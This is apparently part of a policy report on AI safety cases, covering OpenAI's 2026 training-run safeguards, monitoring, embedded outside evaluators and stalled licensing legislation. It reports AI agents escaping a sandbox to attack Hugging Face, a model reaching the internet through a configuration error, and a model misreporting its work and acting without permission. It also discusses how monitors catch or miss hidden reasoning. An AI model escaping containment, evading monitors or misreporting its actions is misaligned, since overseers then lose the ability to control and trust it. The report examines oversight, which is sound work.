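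| Anthropic, Mythos Preview update, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly; Redwood criticised the assessment | Weakly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic, August 2026 Risk Report | Yes | Yes, in the most detail | Partly; METR on one chapter, SecureBio's review under way in October | Weakly, for the same reason |
| OpenAI, system cards from ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra, 2025 to 2026 | Yes, through the Preparedness Framework | Partly; the framework supplies much of the reasoning | Partly; the framework leaves outside review to OpenAI | Yes, within the company |

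## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

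Until then, most safety arguments that developers had written supported a decision to release a model. Such an argument could not have prevented the break-in, which happened during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should also have to justify continuing to train a model.

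### The pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The company took these steps partly because of the break-in and partly because it had determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

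In September, another model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet, where it queried a public chatbot. In the week of 21 September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its most capable models. The pause also covered testing, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that it did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said the model was not affected by the training pause. Altman described the decision as fairly normal, since the model would not have been good for users.

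OpenAI accepted delays and costs in these months. But it acted after accidents and bad test results, and there is no sign that a failed safety case led to any of the pauses.

### What a training safety case should cover

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. It proposed requiring "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

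The technical part of the guidelines covers alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the measures.

**Alignment.** The developer tries to ensure that training does not reward bad behaviour. AI agents and people check the training data, and the developer adjusts the automated graders to penalise models that cheat to score highly. The graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and sets limits beyond which the run must not go ahead.

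**Containment.** The developer uses versions of the model from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and everything around it, including any service the model could access, and then fixes the weaknesses they find. It keeps records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, to protect the evidence from both agents and careless employees.

A live monitoring system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically.

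In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the alignment measures support a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument. During training, the developer does not yet know how the model will turn out, so it has to rely mostly on the control argument.

OpenAI's monitoring gives some idea of how strong that argument is. Under its August rules, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they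 had breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later.

An hour would therefore have been more than enough time in July. The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI expanded the system after July and knew what that attack looked like. Neither result is much evidence about an agent that could do serious damage in ten minutes, or one that acts in ways the monitors do not recognise. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers.

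### Who can stop a run

The guidelines also describe how a company should review the case. Someone outside the team that wrote it prepares a dissenting report as a "pre-mortem", imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why. This is similar to the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues wanted outside experts to write, except that a company employee can write it.

Several senior managers then review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for responding to any incident, and this should count in their performance reviews. Auditors and the board's safety committee should have access to the case.

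The company also needs a plan for pausing the run if something invalidates the case. It should be able to return to an earlier version of the model and to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output. Without that tracing, the company might stop a bad run but keep using data the model had produced or scores it had given to other models.

After a misalignment incident, staff should look for the root cause, check how well detection worked, and tell colleagues and eventually the public. More serious incidents go to more senior people. Mowshowitz would also count an attempt as an incident if safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. He is right, because a model that abandons an attempt only when it expects to fail may try again when its chances are better.

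He thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today" but would still fall short of a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about relying on lists of dangers, which was also his objection to Anthropic's threat model.

The most important difference between OpenAI's guidelines and other developers' rules is that OpenAI's apply earlier. Google DeepMind can develop a model without a safety case, and Anthropic dropped its requirement for an affirmative case in February 2026. However, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

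### From aspiration to practice

By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had "introduced" safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it thinks frontier training should happen without live internet access. As more people use the model, alignment and controls built into the product become more important.

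The post is less definite about who reviews the decisions, which "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. A veto for the head of safety would be a stronger check than review by an advisory group, if OpenAI uses it. The word "introduced" also leaves unclear how many runs have a safety case and how closely those cases follow the September guidelines.

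No safety case for an OpenAI training run had become public by early December. Under an agreement signed on 16 November, OpenAI is due to give the research organisation Transluce "safety case documentation" as part of a study of its alignment tests.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry adopt a similar principle. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The plan resembles the early-warning threshold that the IDAIS signatories proposed in Venice in 2024. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. Common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind less careful rivals.

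The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention down. This seems a sensible place to start, since OpenAI depends heavily on monitoring during training.

To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of N tokens and the model gave the correct token at position i a probability of pᵢ, then

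perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the measure's figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models' progress, but outsiders cannot verify them because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

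Perplexity is an awkward measure for this purpose because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss the gains from the stage of training that OpenAI's guidelines cover, and the other evaluations would have to detect them.

The proposal appeared hours after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward ideas for legislation. It leaves the main decisions for later. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not settle where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it. The proposal also does not settle who would enforce the limits.

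### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower development and for independent evaluators working inside AI companies. Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk also supported the idea, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

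Anthropic gave METR this kind of access in October. OpenAI's November agreements with four organisations were considerably narrower. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
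| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests done after training | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims:

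1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim is the most important because it supports the one before it. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence. There is already reason for concern, as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) mentions a drop in how well people can monitor the written reasoning of Astra-class models.

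Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Critics say these arrangements fall well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for embedded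 evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap for training safety cases, because although an outsider can learn a lot about a model from its test results, they would need meeting minutes, messages and conversations with staff to find out whether a reviewer objected to a run and what happened next.

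That gap is more worrying because OpenAI fired three of its own researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the time it published the guidelines. Wang had co-led its safety case programme. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and committed a further "significant breach of trust", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the three believe they were fired for safety advocacy.

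Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Whatever the reason, their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to share concerns with outside assessors or to write a forceful dissent about a training run, even though the guidelines ask someone to do so.

Other developers have only partly followed OpenAI's example. Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. There is little sign that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has adopted safety cases for training runs or given outside evaluators employee-level access.

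### A veto inside the company

A training safety case that followed the September guidelines would pass the first two of the four tests, because it would have to contain an argument, based on evidence, that the run's remaining risk was acceptable. The public has not seen any of OpenAI's cases, so it is unknown whether they meet this standard.

OpenAI's safety cases partly pass the third test, independent review. The dissenting report is useful even if a colleague writes it, because it gives the senior reviewers an argument against the run before they decide. Auditors could provide a more independent check, but Transluce's task is to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which are only part of the evidence. None of the four organisations has the job of deciding whether a safety case is good enough for a run to continue.

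The fourth test can be read in two ways. On the favourable reading, OpenAI has created a real internal veto. Any of several senior people, at least one of them responsible for safety, could stop a very expensive run. That is a considerable change from an advisory group whose recommendations the leadership could reject. The veto is also more credible than it would have been a year earlier, because OpenAI has been willing to pause training and shelve a model.

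On the other reading, the company is still approving its own training runs. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has a stake in its success. OpenAI can rewrite the guidelines, and it chooses who fills the positions and which outsiders may look. No public authority has to accept a safety case before a run continues, though one can act afterwards, as California did in November when it sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's Attorney General described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

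Both readings describe the rules accurately. It is less clear whether the veto would work when a run was going well commercially and nothing had yet gone wrong. The pauses of 2026 do not show whether it would, because by then OpenAI already had to explain an attack on another company. A run that reviewers stopped because the written case was inadequate would be better evidence, but no such decision is publicly known.

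## Why no jurisdiction requires a regulator-approved safety case

As of early December 2026, no major AI jurisdiction makes a developer wait for a public authority to accept its safety case before training or releasing a frontier model. Lawmakers have proposed something close to this several times since 2023. Some of the reasons these proposals failed are good arguments against the idea, while others, such as the prospect of a presidential veto, would block it regardless of its merits.

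### What the law requires now

The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety test results for the largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump issued another order in June 2026. It requests early access to models so that the government can oversee them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

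In September, Trump and six chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Several bills in Congress would go further, but Tam noted in late November that none had become law.

British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those they consider too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. AISI has no statutory power either, so developers work with it voluntarily.

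China comes closest to prior approval. Rules from 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for the registration before they launch a chatbot, so regulators can hold back a product. But the assessment deals mainly with the content a chatbot produces, including politically forbidden content, and the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public. The rules do not require a company to argue that its model won't cause a catastrophe.

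South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. They do not need the ministry's approval. Japan's 2025 AI law only asks companies to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties.

### Licensing proposals in Congress, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. A company would have had to test its models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The licence would have depended mainly on the company's procedures, so the body would not necessarily have judged whether each model was safe.

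In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed something closer to a regulator-approved safety case. Under their framework, a developer would need a licence before releasing a frontier model. Federal reviewers would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, and the licence would specify how widely the developer could share the model. To get the licence, a developer would probably have had to write something like a safety case.

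Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill to create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would not have had to pass the tests, and Congress would have decided later whether to base a permanent approval system on the results.

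### The federal drafts of 2026

More proposals appeared in 2026, most of them less demanding than Romney's framework. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a legal basis and $100 million a year to write voluntary standards and evaluate models. It would also have required large developers to report serious incidents.

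The same two members introduced a stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require ongoing safety assessments, incident reports and independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) provides for licensed "independent verification organizations" and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could come sooner, based on a preliminary determination, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

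Meanwhile, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. A duty to prove reasonable care on request is quite close to a duty to write a safety case. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), negotiators were considering a role for the federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

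Two other members of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Under a permanent ban, a developer could not release a superintelligent system no matter how good its safety case was.

### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's two proposals

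OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) argues that frontier companies currently set most of their own rules for managing risks, and that publicly accountable standards should replace this "private governance". It says OpenAI's Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI would include common tests and independent assessments.

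The blueprint's main requirement is that CAISI evaluate each model before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. If the law allowed six weeks and an evaluation took eight, the developer could release the model two weeks before the government had the results. Such delays would be more likely when CAISI had many models to evaluate.

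Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted the government to block dangerous models the way it grounds unsafe aircraft. The draft bill his company showed to lawmakers in October was narrower. It would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that get out of their developer's control.

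The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model under Anthropic's draft bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports, citing Politico, that the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

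Six weeks later, Amodei proposed something much closer to prior approval. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation. The conservative opinion site Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the proposal, summarises them in some detail:

1. A developer assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and shares sensitive evidence with evaluators or regulators.
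2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test the model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Evaluators with access like that of employees work inside every frontier company.
4. A developer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and blocks models that cross a threshold without meeting them, even when no disaster is imminent.

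A law that combined the first, second and fifth principles could in effect require a regulator-approved safety case without using the term. That would depend on what the risk assessment had to contain, and on whether a developer had to wait for the agency's decision or could proceed unless the agency objected.

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What the developer must provide | Who checks it | Who can stop the model |
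|---|---|---|---|
| Romney and colleagues, 2024 | Enough safeguards to earn a licence | Federal reviewers | The reviewers, by refusing a licence |
| OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 | A model for testing | CAISI, before release | Nobody outside the company |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety assessments and incident reports | Licensed private organisations | Commerce Department, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
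| Senate talks, September 2026 | Proof of reasonable steps, if asked | Government auditors | The government, probably with a role for the courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Test results, safety plans and public reports | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if a listed risk is imminent |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | A risk assessment before training or internal use | Government or licensed testers | An agency, if the risk is unacceptable or safeguards are missing |

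The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both let the government stop a model but put the burden of proof on the government. Suppose tests leave real doubt about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An offshore-style regulator could refuse permission because the company had not shown that the model was safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to find that a catastrophic risk was present or impending, and the same tests might not support that finding.

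### Two parliamentary reports in Britain

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill, and two parliamentary committees called for one within about two months of each other.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a ban on some uses of AI and said that other systems with a high risk of harming human rights "should require prior approval". But the committee was concerned with risks such as discrimination and invasion of privacy as well as larger dangers, and it did not specify a safety case as the way to get approval.

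In *Guardrails for Growth*, published on 18 November, the Commons business committee asks for more of the other parts of a safety case. According to SCL, a technology law association, the committee found developers had promised MPs not to release unsafe models, but used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they met them.

The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to back their safety claims with evidence, and independent reviewers to check the assessment before deployment. Developers would have to give outside evaluators meaningful access and reassess a system after any material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would give them technical advice, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

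That regulator could:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service whose risks the developer could not control.

A law like this would meet all four tests for a safety case if the independent assessment had to support a conclusion about acceptable risk. It would not necessarily require the regulator to approve the safety case, because a regulator with the power to prohibit a release could let it proceed by saying nothing. Adding the human rights committee's rule on prior approval would make approval a requirement.

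The British government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply to *Guardrails for Growth* is not due until January 2027. It currently leaves AI mostly to the regulators of each sector. A lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* says it is unclear whether the government will keep refining that approach or create a single statutory body.

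### Is the science good enough?

The most defensible explanation for why no jurisdiction requires regulators to approve safety cases is that nobody knows how to write or judge a convincing one for a very capable model. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues gave this as a reason for regulators to wait, and later experience partly supports them. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it accepted the conclusion but not the evidence, which would have left a regulator with little basis for approval.

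Companies already decide whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. Google DeepMind's rules require an internal body to approve the most dangerous models, and OpenAI says it uses safety cases for training runs. If executives can judge the evidence well enough to release a model, a regulator with the same evidence and competent staff could presumably do so too. But a regulator may have to defend a refusal in court, so it may not be able to rely on its experts' overall impression as a company can.

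Immature science is a better reason to start with modest requirements than to leave the decision to developers indefinitely. The EU and the American states have started modestly, by collecting documents first. But if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, that is as much a reason to withhold the model as to withhold the regulation, as Bengio and colleagues argued in 2023.

### Who would do the reviewing?

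Few qualified reviewers exist. At a May 2026 hearing in Illinois, one opponent of the state's audit requirement said that it "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist" (NPR Illinois, *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”*, 2026). Illinois still passed the law, but the shortage delayed the audits until 2028.

A shortage of experts may also matter less for a national regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and suggests that government assessment could be set up faster than a new private market and be more independent. A government would still have to hire people whom AI companies can pay much more, but it would need dozens rather than thousands.

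Auditors' independence is a harder problem. Hot Air claims that the outside auditors available to the government are all functionally tied to Anthropic through funding, personal relationships and the effective altruism movement. It concludes that Anthropic controls them, which goes well beyond its evidence. METR, for example, has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate. But the field is small, and many of its members have worked or studied together. The FRONTIER Act addresses this worry by having Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verification organisations are independent of the industry.

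### The strongest argument against licensing

Dean Ball objects that an agency licensing AI the way the United States licenses drugs would be too powerful and too exposed to political pressure. The strongest reason for this objection is that people use the same general-purpose model to study viruses, draft a speech and run an election campaign, so a government that can withhold the model has some control over all of these activities. By contrast, a drug regulator that refuses to approve a pill does not affect what people can read or write.

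The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* similarly warns that officials could shut down a company's models because they dislike the company or what its models produce. An official could also refuse to approve a model out of caution, since voters are more likely to blame a regulator for a disaster than for a discovery that the refusal prevented.

Recent events make the fear of arbitrary power more credible. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) quotes Representative Ted Lieu saying that the Commerce Department had resorted "embarrassingly" to an export law because of the models' hacking abilities. Although the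 department may have been right about the danger, a company cannot easily prepare a safety argument for a decision that officials make under a law written for something else.

The best reply is that the government stopped Anthropic's models without a licensing law, so the lack of one does not prevent arbitrary shutdowns. A statute could limit officials to a short list of dangers, require them to give reasons and let the company appeal. Romney's framework had such a list, and the offshore regulations allow appeals. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would presumably have had to convince a judge in June.

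The Cato Institute would accept government action if it depended on a clear threshold and the government had to defend the shutdown before a judge. It cites Anthropic's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion as an example of such a threshold. After a disaster, it would be clear whether the threshold had been met. Before release, though, a judge would have to decide whether a model was likely to cause that much harm, which is the same difficult judgement that a safety case is meant to support.

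Ball's objection is strong against an agency with broad discretion. It is weaker against a narrow approval rule for a few very capable models, though its scope may grow. The risk of abuse also depends on who governs, and supporters of licensing should ask whether they would trust their proposed agency under a president they opposed.

### Protecting the large companies

Another common objection, which Anderljung and colleagues raised in 2023, is that licences protect established companies from competition. Critics of Amodei now argue that he wants to slow down his company's rivals with rules it already follows. Hot Air also published the complaint that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use.

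That number alone would cover many smaller developers. But the framework behind Anthropic's bill also limits the rules to developers with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the bill keeps that condition, few start-ups would need to comply, and a company that spends $1 billion on research can afford a safety case.

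The worry is more serious for a well-funded newcomer whose first powerful model has to satisfy reviewers who know only the existing companies' methods. This is a reason to let developers choose how they prove safety, and safety cases give them more freedom to do so than detailed rules. But the worry only weakly explains why legislators haven't required regulator-approved safety cases, because the lighter laws they passed instead impose much of the same paperwork.

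### China and trade secrets

Opponents of strict rules often say the rules would help China. Hot Air notes that an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, which released new model weights nearly every month in 2026. It reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is poor evidence that two models are equally capable. But if the gap really is that small, keeping an American model off the market does little to keep its abilities from attackers, who can download a Chinese model instead.

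According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as export controls on chips, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The longer approval takes, the weaker this reply becomes. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. An offshore operator normally submits its safety case six months before production begins, and a delay that long before every release would be far more costly in the AI industry.

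The China argument is therefore a serious argument about how fast approval should be and how much it should cover, especially for the United States. It explains policy elsewhere less well, because Britain and Japan have few companies competing for the lead, and China has its own form of approval for public chatbots.

Trade secrets are an even weaker explanation, because regulators in many industries read confidential documents, and the EU's AI Office already receives almost complete Model Reports. A government that wanted to see the evidence could require it and punish leaks. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for private reviewers, and Mowshowitz thinks it is one reason AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. It is also a good reason to keep parts of a safety case from the public, and Illinois exempted some audit material from its freedom of information law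 for this reason.

### The veto and the fight over state laws

In the United States, the main obstacles are now political. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. The November elections gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

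That is not enough to make law against the president's wishes. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protections, incident reports and kill switches might attract that much support, but he does not list licensing among them.

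What Congress is likely to pass affects what people propose, though not whether regulator approval would make AI safer. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, which were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". Some recent proposals may therefore be modest because of guesses about Congress more than doubts about safety cases.

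The federal government has also tried to restrain the states. In December 2025, Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill's author was a Republican and that a House committee had passed it without dissent. An administration that opposed even disclosure rules would be very unlikely to accept a state licensing requirement.

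Congress has been less willing to override (or "preempt") state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

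Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan proposed changing that clause so that more protective state laws would stay in force. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, although his company's draft bill would override some state laws.

Federal opposition is the most important reason why a federal approval law is unlikely before 2029, even if the law's supporters win the other arguments. But it cannot fully explain why no jurisdiction requires approval. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, when Biden was still president, and even that bill did not require official approval. California, New York and Illinois then chose disclosure laws themselves. Federal politics also does not directly explain why Britain has no bill.

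### What voluntary testing can replace

Governments may also have felt less need for a law because developers were already letting them test models. Voluntary testing is a sensible way to begin, because AISI gained access to frontier models without waiting for Parliament to legislate and built expertise that a regulator would need. Companies may also speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish them.

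Voluntary testing is weak because a developer can stop taking part whenever it likes. Anthropic did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI before release. Whatever the company's reasons, AISI had no power to demand access or to delay the release until it got it. Anthropic has argued for compulsory testing more than most developers have, so the British government cannot assume that even a sympathetic company will always cooperate.

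The missed test of Mythos 5.1 undermines the claim that voluntary access makes a legal duty unnecessary, though it does not show that the model was dangerous or that AISI's earlier work was useless. Voluntary access would fall short even if every company submitted every model, because AISI can tell a developer that its safeguards are poor but cannot make it delay release to fix them. The business committee reached much the same view and wants AISI to keep its scientific role while a separate regulator gets the power to refuse approval.
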